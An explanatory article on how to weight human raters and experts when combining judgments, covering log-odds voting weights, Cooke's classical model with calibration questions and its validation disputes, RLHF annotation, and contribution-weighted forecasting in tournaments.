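# Weighting human raters by track record or by inferred rationality

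## What does it mean to weight raters, and where can the weights come from?

Weighting raters means letting some people's judgments count for more than others' when combining several judgments of the same question into one answer. A rater is anyone whose judgment is included, such as a volcanologist on an advisory panel, a volunteer forecasting an election, or an annotator, a worker who compares a chatbot's answers. The mathematics goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who analysed majority votes in 1785. Weighting is now a practical matter for companies that train AI systems on human opinion.

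The combining rule is usually a weighted sum. If rater *i* states a probability *xᵢ*, the group's probability is *w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …*, with weights that add up to 1. If the raters vote between two options, each option's score is the sum of the weights of the raters who chose it, and the option with the higher score wins.

### Three sources of weights

With equal weights, the sum becomes a simple average or a majority vote, which requires no information about the raters. In *Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds*, Budescu and Chen studied a website where 1,233 volunteers gave probabilities for 104 events in politics, policy, military affairs, business and the economy. The simplest group forecast for each event is the mean of the volunteers' probabilities. Condorcet provided an argument for equal weighting by showing that if raters err independently and each is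 right more often than not, the probability that a majority vote is correct approaches certainty as the group grows.

Track-record weights depend on how well each person did on questions whose answers the analyst knows or later learns. In *The Kolumbo Volcanic Field, Greece*, a study of an undersea volcano near Santorini, Bevilacqua, de' Michieli Vitturi and colleagues (2025) asked 15 specialists 64 questions they wanted answered, including the chance of an eruption in the next 30 years. Nobody could check the answer to that question, so the team also set calibration questions, which come from the same field but have known answers. Their *Questionnaires adopted in the Kolumbo elicitation* lists 20 of these, one of them struck out as ambiguous. One question asked how many tonnes of sulphur dioxide the volcano Stromboli typically emits in a day. The specialists gave a low, a middle and a high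 value for each question. In this procedure, known as the classical model, the analyst scores each expert on all the calibration questions together and derives the weights from the scores (Tadini, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2026, *Software-driven structured expert judgment*).

Inferred weights are calculated from the judgments alone, without an answer key. Suppose annotators A, B and C each read the same 100 pairs of chatbot answers and mark the better answer in every pair. A and B make the same choice in 82 pairs, and C agrees with each of them in 58. Two people with accuracies *p* and *q* who err independently agree with probability *pq + (1−p)(1−q)*. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) uses this formula to model how competent one reviewer looks to another. Only two sets of accuracies for A, B and C reproduce all three counts exactly: (0.9, 0.9, 0.6) and (0.1,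 0.1, 0.4). An analyst who assumes that annotators are right more often than wrong chooses the first set and gives C less weight, but agreement alone cannot justify that assumption. Reward learning, in which an AI system infers from people's choices what they want, has its own version of inferred reliability, a number called beta.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while one who says 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. The score also rewards honesty, because someone who believes the probability is *q* and states *x* has an expected score of *q(1−x)² + (1−q)x²*, which is smallest when *x* equals *q*.

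Groups get Brier scores in the same way. In Budescu and Chen's example, nine people give an average probability of 0.2 to an event that then happens, so the group scores 0.64. A tenth person's forecast of 0.7 is not especially good, but it raises the group's mean to 0.25 and improves the score to about 0.56.

Weights tend to look good on the questions used to set them, because they partly reflect raters' luck on those questions. An out-of-sample test avoids this by comparing weighting methods on questions that weren't used to set the weights. Budescu and Chen left out one event at a time, computed weights from the other 103, and used them to forecast the omitted event. Because the other 103 could include events that resolved after the omitted one, they also ran a stricter test on 90 new events, updating the weights only as each event resolved.

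A scientific committee has assessed the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat since the late 1990s, usually forecasting about a year ahead. Aspinall and Wadge (2015), in *Risk assessment case history*, checked 110 of its scenario probabilities against what happened. Of the 75 that concerned threats to life, 83% had a better Brier score than an uninformed baseline forecast. This is good evidence that the panel forecasts well, but it doesn't show whether weighting the experts helped, because the study did not compare the panel's forecasts with an equal-weight average of the same experts.

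### Preferences and the training of chatbots

Chatbot developers collect a different sort of judgment, the pairwise preference, in which an annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes how these preferences shape a chatbot through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Where several people have judged the same outputs, the developer combines their verdicts, for instance by majority rule. The developer then uses the combined verdicts to train a reward model, a separate model that can score any output, including ones no human has seen. Finally, the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce outputs that score higher. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the preferences, but they too need a rule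 for when annotators disagree.

The analogy with forecasting is limited. Forecasters can be scored once the deadline passes and it is known whether the event happened, but for most preferences, such as which of two condolence messages is better, no later event settles the question. Some annotation tasks do have answers, such as whether a chatbot got a date right, and annotators can build a track record on those. But when annotators simply say which output they prefer, Coyne argues, we don't have to treat their replies as evidence about any fact.

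Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, suggest that where no correct choice exists, one can define it as the choice an infinitely large population would make by majority vote. Accuracy then has a meaning again, and the same arithmetic applies. However, a rater with unusual tastes counts as inaccurate for that reason alone.

The Kolumbo panel falls somewhere between forecasters and annotators. Some of its questions, such as the volume of magma that erupted in 1650, may never get a definite answer, but the experts have scores on related questions. Their weights are useful only to the extent that those scores predict accuracy on the unanswered questions.

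### The best weights when accuracy is known

For one simple case, theory settles what the weights should be. Take a question with two options, one of them right. Each rater *i* picks the right one with a known probability *pᵢ*, the raters err independently, and beforehand both options are equally likely. The rule that is right most often is a weighted vote in which each person's weight is the log-odds of being correct:

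*wᵢ = ln( pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) )*

Nitzan and Paroush proved this in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982); Shapley and Grofman also credit an earlier proof of Shapley's from 1979. Berend and Kontorovich give a short version in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013), roughly as follows. Suppose one camp votes for option X and the rest vote for option Y. If X is right, the probability of this exact split is the product of *p* over the X camp times the product of *1−p* over the Y camp. If Y is right, *p* and *1−p* swap places. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the product of *p/(1−p)* over the X camp, divided by the same product over the Y camp. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so X is the likelier answer exactly when its camp has the larger total of log-odds. A rule that picks the likelier answer for every possible split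 is right at least as often as any other rule.

A rater at 0.5 gets a weight of zero. Someone below 0.5 gets a negative weight, which amounts to counting the vote for the other side. If one option was likelier to begin with, its prior log-odds join the sum. And a person's weight depends on nobody else's accuracy, which Shapley and Grofman call "quite counterintuitive". How much influence the weight buys does depend on the company, as small groups show:

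| Accuracies | Log-odds weights | What the weighted vote amounts to | Weighted accuracy | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 2.20, 0.41, 0.41 | The 0.9 rater decides | 0.900 | 0.792 |
| 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.85, 0.41, 0.41 | The 0.7 rater decides | 0.700 | 0.696 |
| 0.7, 0.65, 0.6 | 0.85, 0.62, 0.41 | Simple majority | 0.719 | 0.719 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 2.20, 2.20, 0.41, 0.41, 0.41 | The 0.9 raters decide if they agree; otherwise the other three break the tie | 0.927 | 0.877 |

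Perfect weights improve accuracy a lot when raters differ a lot, and very little when they are similar. In the top row, the two 0.6 raters have a combined weight of 0.81 against the 0.9 rater's 2.20, so they can never outvote the 0.9 rater, and the group is right exactly as often as that one person. Majority voting is eleven percentage points less accurate. If a 0.7 rater replaces the 0.9 rater, the weighted vote still follows the best person, 0.85 to 0.81, but it is barely more accurate than a majority vote.

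Simulations by Abramowitz and colleagues fit this, even with imperfect weights. They drew the accuracies of five voters and a sixth person at random from the same distribution, and the sixth person estimated the voters' weights. With accuracies spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the majority vote was right 89.7% of the time and the weighted vote 93.6%. With accuracies bunched just above 0.5, the figures were 64.7% and 67.3%. The largest gain, from 79.7% to 85.7%, came from a distribution in which high accuracy was rare.

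Weights can be fairly rough, because the decision depends only on which groups of raters can outvote which others. In the five-person group in the table, weights of 1/3, 1/3, 1/9, 1/9 and 1/9 produce the same decisions as the exact log-odds.

The most worrying assumption is that raters vote independently. Suppose two raters with accuracy 0.8 always vote alike, perhaps because they read the same newspaper, and a third rater has accuracy 0.9. The formula gives the pair a combined weight of 2.77 and the third rater 2.20, so the pair always outvotes the third rater and the group is right 80% of the time, although following the third rater alone would make it right 90% of the time. Shapley and Grofman propose sorting raters into blocs that are independent of one another, finding the best rule within each bloc, and then weighting each bloc as if it were one voter, which requires knowing which raters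 belong to the same bloc. The 1982 theorem also concerns people who have identical objectives and differ only in ability, which reasonably describes forecasters but may not describe people stating preferences.

### Estimating accuracy from a short record

The analyst doesn't know the raters' true accuracies. The obvious substitute is the share of test questions each rater got right, but that share is very noisy when there are few questions. Its standard error is *√(p(1−p)/m)* for a rater with true accuracy *p* who answers *m* questions. For a rater with a true accuracy of 0.7 and ten test questions, the standard error is about 0.14, which is larger than the gap between the 0.7 and the 0.6 raters. Ten questions is a realistic number, since the volunteers in Budescu and Chen's data forecast ten events each on average.

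Weights are easiest to learn in the groups where they are most useful. In the group with a 0.7 rater, a particular 0.6 rater will outscore the 0.7 rater about 24% of the time over ten questions and tie another 17%. Each person would have to answer 180 questions before the gap between the two was twice the standard error of the difference. Giving the decision to the 0.7 rater gains only 0.004 over a majority vote, while giving it to a 0.6 rater by mistake loses almost 0.10. In the group with a 0.9 rater, the potential gain is 0.108, and a given 0.6 rater matches or beats the 0.9 rater over ten questions only about 8% of the time.

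Putting the observed share of right answers straight into the log-odds formula also gives an infinite weight to any rater with a perfect score. A rater with an accuracy of 0.9 has a 35% chance of a perfect score on ten questions. Berend and Kontorovich analyse two remedies. A cautious rule weights each rater by the observed share minus one half. A Bayesian rule starts from a prior belief about accuracy. In its simplest form, it adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to every record, so ten out of ten gives a weight of 2.40 and seven out of ten gives 0.69 instead of 0.85.

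They compared the rules on five simulated raters. In one set-up, they chose the raters' accuracies to make the gap between the cautious rule and the ideal one as large as possible, and the raw log-odds became the best of the learned rules at about 13 test questions per rater. When they instead drew accuracies at random between 0 and 1, the raw log-odds needed about 60 questions per rater to overtake the cautious rule. The Bayesian rule beat both there at every length of record, partly because its prior matched the way the accuracies were drawn.

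Sometimes the analyst knows only how the raters rank by accuracy, say from a leaderboard. *Aggregating Binary Judgments Ranked By Accuracy*, by Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, derives a rule for this situation that guards against the worst case. The analyst goes down the list from the most accurate rater, keeps a running count of how far each answer is ahead, and chooses the answer that had the biggest lead at any point. If the best of three raters disagrees with the other two, the rule gives a tie. The table shows why it must. The same ranking is compatible with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, where the analyst should follow the best rater, and with 0.7, 0.65 and 0.6, where the analyst should follow the majority.

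## How does structured expert judgment turn a track record into weights, and do they hold up?

Ten right-or-wrong answers barely distinguish a rater who is right 70% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time, and scientists on an advisory panel rarely have time to answer many more. Structured expert judgment, which questions experts under fixed rules so that their answers can serve as data, gets more information from each answer by asking for a range. Its best-known weighting method is the classical model, which produced the Kolumbo weights. Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology developed the model in the late 1980s and named it for its resemblance to classical hypothesis testing. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reviewed 45 panels that had used it for clients, on subjects from nuclear accidents to falls from ladders.

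Experts give a low, middle and high value for each question, which are their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) quotes a calibration question from a panel at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention: of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested in 2016, how many contained Salmonella? An expert who answers 50, 180 and 600 sees a 5% chance that the number is below 50, an even chance that it is below 180, and a 5% chance that it is above 600. The true number was 200. Experts answer the target questions, the ones the client cares about, in the same form.

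### Choosing the calibration questions

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, want calibration questions to be close to the target questions, so they prefer to ask about measurements that will soon appear in the same field. In their example, a panel estimates vaccination rates in November, a month before the official report comes out. Their second choice is either past data that the experts haven't seen or forecasts from a neighbouring field. Sometimes only the neighbouring field has data. One panel had to judge the effects of a parasite in an oyster species, but no data existed on that pairing, so the analysts asked about the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster.

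General-knowledge questions are no substitute for questions from the experts' own field. Cooke and Goossens cite research in which scores on almanac questions did not predict how well experts judged quantities in their field. Skill may not even carry over between two tasks in the same field. Hanea and Nane mention two studies in which people who gave better percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how those quantities depend on each other.

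Cooke originally recommended eight to ten calibration questions. Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15, but they note that this number comes from experience and not from research on experts' behaviour or fatigue.

### Scoring an expert

The three percentiles divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst counts how many true values actually fell into each interval and computes

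*r = 2M · [ s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄) ]*

Here *M* is the number of calibration questions, each *s* is the share of true values that fell in an interval, and each *p* is the share the expert's percentiles imply for that interval. If the shares match exactly, *r* is zero. The expert's statistical accuracy is a p-value, the probability that someone whose percentiles were correct would get an *r* at least this large by chance. The analyst calculates it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

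Suppose the counts over ten questions are 1, 4, 4 and 1. The two outer intervals contribute 2 × 0.1 × ln 2 = 0.139 to the bracket, and the two inner intervals contribute 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = −0.094. Multiplying the total by 20 gives *r* = 0.89 and a p-value of 0.83. This is the highest p-value possible with ten questions, because a perfect match would need half a true value in each outer interval. With counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3, *r* is 15.0 and the p-value is about 0.002. This expert's 90% ranges missed the true value six times out of ten. Someone with correct 90% ranges would miss at least six times in about one of every 6,800 sets of ten questions.

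An expert could get a respectable p-value by giving enormous ranges, so the classical model also scores information, which measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are. The analyst first sets a background range for each question, running from the lowest to the highest value anyone on the panel gave (including the true value, if known) plus a tenth of that distance at each end. The score compares the expert's distribution with a flat one over that range:

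*I = p₁ ln(p₁/b₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/b₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/b₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/b₄)*

Each *b* is the share of the background range that lies in the interval. On a percentage scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15, and one who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, so halving the width roughly doubles the score here. The answers 15, 17 and 75 span a wider range but also score about 1.15, because they place 45% of the probability between 15 and 17. An expert's information score is the average over the questions.

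### Turning scores into weights

An expert's weight is proportional to statistical accuracy times information, or to zero if statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff. Before any cutoff, a panel of four might look like this:

| Expert | True values per interval | 90% ranges containing the true value | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 8 of 10 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 66% |
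| B | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 10 of 10 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 22% |
| C | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6 of 10 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 12% |
| D | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 4 of 10 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0.3% |

Expert D is twice as informative as A but gets almost no weight. To match A's weight, D would need an information score of about 460, but the 322 experts whose scores Hanea and Nane plot all fall between 0.25 and 3.81. Real panels can be even more lopsided. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that across 33 panels, the best expert's statistical accuracy was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's.

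Statistical accuracy is a crude basis for weights. Hanea and Nane show that with ten questions the chi-square distribution is a poor approximation, and they advise against reading much into differences between scores above about 0.05. They construct two experts with identical 90% ranges, one of whom also gets four medians exactly right. A true value equal to the median counts as falling in the interval below it, so this expert's counts across the four intervals become 1, 6, 2 and 1, and the score drops from 0.83 to 0.39. Because weights are proportional to these scores, the expert with the four exact medians would get less than half the other's weight if their information scores were similar.

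The analyst chooses the cutoff by trying several. In the panel of four, a cutoff just above D's score leaves A, B and C with almost the same weights as before. A cutoff just above C's score gives A 75% of the weight and B 25%, and one just above B's leaves only A. The analyst computes the combined distribution for each cutoff, scores it on the calibration questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cutoff with the highest product of statistical accuracy and information. In 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, one expert ended up with all the weight.

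Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, gives two reasons not to search directly for the weights that produce the best combination. Such weights don't reflect how well each person did, and experts might tilt their answers to gain influence. The cutoff lets Cooke prove that, over a long series of questions, experts maximise their expected weight by stating what they believe. However, the cutoff can rule out a better combination. In a Dutch real-estate panel, two of the portfolio managers would have made a better combination than the one who received all the weight, but a third manager ranked between them, so including both would have meant including the third. The proof also doesn't cover short questionnaires. If expert B in the table had deliberately given one absurd range, the counts could have been 1, 4, 5 and 0, and B's statistical accuracy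 would have risen from 0.55 to 0.68.

These are global weights, which stay the same for every question. Item weights instead use the expert's information score on each question rather than their average. Suppose a target question falls outside A's speciality, so A gives a very wide range, with an information score of 0.2. If the others answer as usual, A's weight on that question falls from 66% to 28%. Experts can therefore lower their own weight on questions they know little about, provided they recognise which questions those are.

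Either way, the analyst takes a weighted average of the experts' whole probability distributions rather than of their percentiles. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the percentiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the distributions keeps both possibilities. On the ground-beef question, the average of the 48 experts' medians was 533, while the medians of the combined distributions, with equal or unequal weights, were close to the true value of 200.

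### The dispute over validation

In the first large comparison, Cooke and Goossens' review, the performance-weighted combination beat both equal weights and the best single expert in 27 of 45 panels, and equal weights came first in only one. The test favoured the method, though, because the analysts had scored each combination on the same questions that set its weights, after choosing the cutoff to maximise that score. Cooke and Goossens acknowledged that no theorem guarantees an advantage for performance weights. If differences in skill vanished outside the calibration questions, they wrote, that would "cast a long shadow over performance-based combination".

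The weights can rarely be checked directly, because clients hire experts for questions that nobody can answer yet. The Dutch real-estate panel is an exception. Its 16 calibration questions concerned office rents in large cities, and a year later the analysts obtained the actual rents on the properties the client had asked about. On all 31 questions, the weighted combination had a statistical accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.005 for equal weights. However, these scores include the calibration questions, and Cooke and Goossens report that the equal-weight medians were slightly closer to the true values.

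Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how well the weights would perform out of sample. Clemen removed one calibration question at a time, recomputed the weights from the rest and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 panels. Chance alone would produce at least 9 wins 21% of the time, so the result does not settle which weighting is better. Clemen also had not picked the panels at random. Cooke (2008) called out-of-sample performance the most important issue Clemen had raised.

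Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng then ran the same kind of test on more panels. In their 2008 analysis of 28 panels, performance weights did significantly better. A year later, with 40 panels, the advantage was no longer significant. In *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, Lin and Cheng (2009) concluded that the method "might have been slightly overrated" and questioned whether the calibration questions were worth their cost.

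Cooke had two complaints about this work. The first was that, for many panels, Lin and Cheng's 2008 scores differ from the published ones. Cooke also could not match six of their 28 panels to any in the database. Some of the published scores came from old software that was itself inaccurate, and some of the discrepancies favor performance weights. For a panel on sulphur trioxide, Lin and Cheng give performance weights a score of 2.53, while Cooke and Goossens report 0.547.

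Cooke also complained that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin. One expert puts the probability of heads at 0.8 and another at 0.2, and each expert's weight is proportional to the probability they gave to the observed tosses. After five heads and five tails, the weights are equal and the combined probability of heads is 0.5. If one tail is left out, the first expert gets four times the second's weight. The combined forecast is then 0.68 for heads and 0.32 for tails, and it is scored on the missing tail. The reverse happens when a head is left out. Over all ten tosses, the forecasts from the learned weights give the results about a hundredth of the probability that the original 50% forecast gives them.

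The example is weaker than it looks because it depends on the tosses coming out exactly even. With seven heads and three tails, the same test makes the learned weights look about 1.6 times better than a flat 50% forecast, even if the coin is fair. For any score that adds up toss by toss, these distortions cancel out on average. The classical model's p-value doesn't add up that way because it comes from pooled counts. Some bias may therefore remain in Clemen's tests and in Lin and Cheng's, though the coin example doesn't show how much. A more practical worry is that removing one question can change an expert's statistical accuracy by a factor of three or more, so each prediction may come from a noticeably different set of weights.

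Other researchers set aside larger groups of questions. Cooke took the 13 panels with at least 16 calibration questions, split each set in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Flandoli and colleagues (2011) drew random splits from five datasets and also got results that generally favoured performance weights, but their code contained errors, and correcting them didn't help performance weights. On a panel about Vesuvius, performance weights scored slightly above equal weights in the original analysis, 0.377 to 0.365, but well below them in the corrected figures in Cooke's supplement, 0.231 to 0.380.

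In 2014, Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani ran the most exhaustive test, trying every way of dividing the calibration questions in 62 panels. A panel with ten questions has 1,022 such splits. Performance weights did better in 45 panels. That count exaggerates the evidence somewhat, because Eggstaff's team had cut some of the largest panels into pieces that shared experts. Colson and Cooke dropped those pieces, along with panels that overlapped with their own data, and found that performance weights did better in 31 of the remaining 40.

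Colson and Cooke then applied a corrected version of Eggstaff's code to 33 newer panels. On the questions that set the weights, performance weights won in 32 panels. To test the weights out of sample, they used 80% of the questions to set them and the remaining 20% to test them, averaging over all such splits. Performance weights won in 26 panels, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. They proposed the 80% rule in the same article, so the result might depend on that choice. Averaged over training sets of every size, performance weights won in 23 panels, which would have a probability of 0.018 if there were no real difference.

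Results for a single panel are much less informative. In a panel on child health insurance in Nebraska, equal weights did better on the questions used to set the weights, but performance weights did better out of sample. In a panel on surgical procedures, labelled San Diego, performance weights clearly won on the questions used to set them but lost out of sample at every size of training set. With ten calibration questions, each split that uses 80% for training leaves only two for the test.

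Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi extended the analysis to 49 panels, and performance weights won in 42. The 49 include the earlier 33, so some of this evidence is not new. But if the earlier results were unchanged, performance weights won in all 16 added panels, which is hard to explain by luck.

### What the weighted combination gains and loses

The winning weights are those with the larger product of statistical accuracy and information. In the 49 panels, performance weights had lower statistical accuracy out of sample, averaging 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights, but made up for it by being more informative. In Colson and Cooke's 33 panels, their information score was about double that of equal weights when at least half the questions were used to set the weights. Four-fifths of the accuracy times twice the information gives a product about 1.6 times as large, close to the overall advantage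 of 1.63 that Cooke and colleagues report.

Cooke and colleagues don't think the loss of accuracy is serious, since a perfectly accurate assessor would average about 0.5. But with only two test questions, even a poor assessor gets a decent score. A combination whose percentiles are exactly right averages 0.56 on two questions, and one whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 60% of the time, with misses split evenly between the two ends, still averages 0.33. A score of 0.43 roughly corresponds to 90% ranges that contain the true value about three-quarters of the time. This conversion is inexact because panels differ in size and off-centre medians also lower the score, but it suggests that the narrower ranges are somewhat too narrow, while the equal-weight ranges are about right.

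The better combination therefore depends on which problem the client most wants to avoid. Someone designing a flood barrier may accept wide ranges if fewer outcomes fall outside them. Someone choosing between two treatments may find that the equal-weight ranges cover every outcome that matters, and so don't help with the choice.

The evidence on best guesses is also mixed. Colson and Cooke report that the weighted combination's median was closer to the truth in 74% of the 75 million out-of-sample predictions that Eggstaff's team generated. Cooke and colleagues compared the size of the errors on the questions that had set the weights. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors typically 1.65 times as large as those of the combination with item weights, and 1.46 times as large as those of the equal-weight combination. These ratios imply that errors with equal weights were only about 1.13 times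 as large as with item weights. Most of the improvement over averaging medians therefore came from asking for ranges and combining whole distributions, which needs no track record.

### Why the best expert matters so much

Colson and Cooke looked for features of a panel that predict whether performance weights will help. The number of experts and the number of calibration questions had no clear effect. The best expert's statistical accuracy mattered most, and its rank correlation with the out-of-sample advantage of performance weights was 0.50. In the 49 panels, performance weights typically scored 2.1 times as high as equal weights if the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5, and only 1.2 times as high otherwise. This fits the earlier arithmetic of weighted votes.

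Following only the best expert is still risky, because a short test may pick the wrong person. Lin and Cheng found that both equal weights and performance weights significantly outperformed the best expert out of sample. The choice of best expert can also be unstable. For a 2018 panel on ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues computed weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight on at least one set, and seven of those eight had no weight on some sets and all of it on others. Changing three questions could therefore change which expert dominated the panel. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests support the general method, not the particular weights a panel produces.

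### Does skill persist from question to question?

Performance weights make sense only if some experts are better than others. The opposite view, which Cooke and colleagues call the random expert hypothesis, is that differences in scores reflect passing influences, such as fatigue or an unlucky choice of questions, rather than lasting differences between people.

They tested it by scrambling panels. For each calibration question, they shuffled the answers among the experts, so that a scrambled expert might have the third expert's answer to the first question and the ninth expert's answer to the second. This doesn't change an equal-weight combination, which still contains the same answers to each question. But if skill is consistent, individual scores move closer together, because scrambling mixes the answers of reliably good experts with those of reliably bad ones.

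Cooke and colleagues made 1,000 scrambled versions of each of the 49 panels. Under the random expert hypothesis, the experts' average statistical accuracy in the real panel should exceed 95% of the scrambled averages in two or three of the 49 cases, but it did so in 20. The worst experts stood out even more clearly than the best, because the scrambled panels reproduced the very low scores less often than the very high ones. From the overall pattern, they estimate that the hypothesis may hold in about a fifth of panels.

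This is good evidence that experts differ consistently across the calibration questions. Cooke and colleagues also argue that rejecting the random expert hypothesis means rejecting the view that equal weights are at least as good as performance weights. That doesn't follow, because a short test can rank experts wrongly even when they differ in skill. Scrambling also uses only the calibration questions, so it can't show that the same experts would do better on the target questions.

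About three-quarters of the 530 experts in the 49 panels had a statistical accuracy below 0.05, the conventional threshold for rejecting a hypothesis, which helps explain why so many panels benefit from weighting. Someone who gives overly narrow ranges on one question will often do it again on the next. Calibration questions can expose that habit even if they don't show who knows most about the subject.

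### Evidence from outside the method's circle

Much of the favourable evidence comes from people who built the method. Cooke developed the classical model, helped write its standard software and co-wrote the reviews of 45, 33 and 49 panels. Mazzuchi, who worked on the exhaustive splits with Eggstaff, co-wrote the review of 49 panels. They have made the data public, so anyone can repeat the analysis, and Cooke's complaints about other people's code were specific enough to check. But they mainly measure performance by the product of scores that the method is designed to maximise.

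Independent results are less favorable. Clemen's test was inconclusive, and the larger of Lin and Cheng's two tests showed no clear advantage, though both tests used the leave-one-out procedure that Cooke disputes. Hanea and Nane recommend the classical model but also cite the critics Bolger and Rowe, who argued in 2015 that only experiments could determine whether weighting experts differently is useful.

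Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, tried the method on 58 people who had answered 13 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey of a particular reef would find. The organisers had randomly assigned them to eight groups, so the comparison could be run eight times. Equal weights and the versions with an optimised cutoff had the same median statistical accuracy, 0.36. The optimised versions were more informative, which raised the median product of statistical accuracy and informativeness from 0.41 to 0.50 with global weights and 0.60 with item weights. But in some groups, the optimised versions' best guesses were less accurate than those of the middle-ranked individual.

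These scores came from the same questions that set the weights, where the method has its greatest advantage. Even so, Hemming and colleagues call the improvement modest and warn that it isn't guaranteed in other cases. They also had trouble finding questions about the reef that would be answered within three to six months, even though scientists monitor it closely. For groups that can't do the extra work, they recommend weighting experts equally rather than picking one with impressive credentials, because years of experience, peer recommendations and self-ratings had all failed to identify the best performers.

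## What did forecasting tournaments find about weighting by past accuracy?

Researchers who work with expert panels struggle to find questions that will soon have answers, but forecasting tournaments have hundreds. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored the best-studied tournament from 2011 to 2015. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, five university groups competed on 500 questions, such as which countries the World Health Organization would declare free of Ebola by a certain date. The winner was the University of Pennsylvania's Good Judgment Project, which collected forecasts from thousands of people.

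According to *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024), each of the project's four seasons lasted about nine months and had 85 to 147 questions that were eventually resolved. Half the questions stayed open for more than 82 days. Forecasters could change their probabilities as often as they liked, and the organisers scored everyone's current forecast each day. An active forecaster could therefore be scored on a hundred questions in a season, while the Kolumbo experts had about 20 calibration questions.

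Past accuracy predicted later accuracy, but not strongly. Among people who gave probabilities and stayed outside the top 2%, ranks in consecutive seasons had a correlation of 0.38, so one season's rank explained about a seventh of the variation in the next season's. Leaving out the top performers probably lowers the correlation somewhat.

### Scoring people by their effect on the crowd

Budescu and Chen's contribution-weighted model weights people by how much each one helps the group. They thought a person's own score was the wrong basis for a weight, because forecasters read the same news and tend to be right or wrong together, so their individual scores mostly reflect how easy the questions were.

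For each resolved event, the analyst scores the crowd's average forecast with and without one person's forecast. The difference is that person's contribution on that event. The analyst averages each person's contributions over all the events they forecast, gives zero weight to anyone whose average is negative, and weights everyone else in proportion to their average. Budescu and Chen applied this only to the 420 volunteers who had forecast at least ten events, because a contribution measured over fewer events could easily be luck.

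Suppose nine forecasters give an average probability of 0.9 to each of four events and 0.2 to a fifth, and all five events happen. The table shows the effect of adding either A or B as the tenth forecaster.

| Tenth forecaster | Forecast for the first four events | Forecast for the fifth | Own Brier score | Crowd's Brier score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | – | – | 0.1360 | – |
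| A | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.130 | 0.1352 | 0.0008 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.160 | 0.1290 | 0.0070 |

A is the more accurate forecaster, but B contributes about nine times as much, because A nearly repeats what the others think and B is the only one who took the fifth event seriously. If A had repeated the others' average exactly, A would have contributed nothing.

A little algebra shows why. Let *m* be the other people's average, *d* the gap between the new person's forecast and *m*, *o* the outcome and *J* the number of people including the new one. The contribution to the Brier score is

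*(d/J) · [ 2(o − m) − d/J ]*

In a large crowd, this is close to *2d(o − m)/J*, which is proportional to the person's disagreement with the crowd multiplied by the crowd's error. People gain the most by disagreeing in the right direction when the crowd is badly wrong.

Budescu and Chen compared several ways of combining the forecasts in their leave-one-out test on 104 events. They scored forecasts on a scale from 0 to 100, which the next table converts to Brier scores:

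| Method | People included | Average | Median | Worst event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution weights | 220 | 0.117 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Equal weights, positive contributors only | 220 | 0.135 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Equal weights | 420 | 0.163 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Weights from people's own scores, top group only | 220 | 0.199 | 0.11 | 0.91 |
| Weights from people's own scores | 420 | 0.227 | 0.17 | 0.75 |

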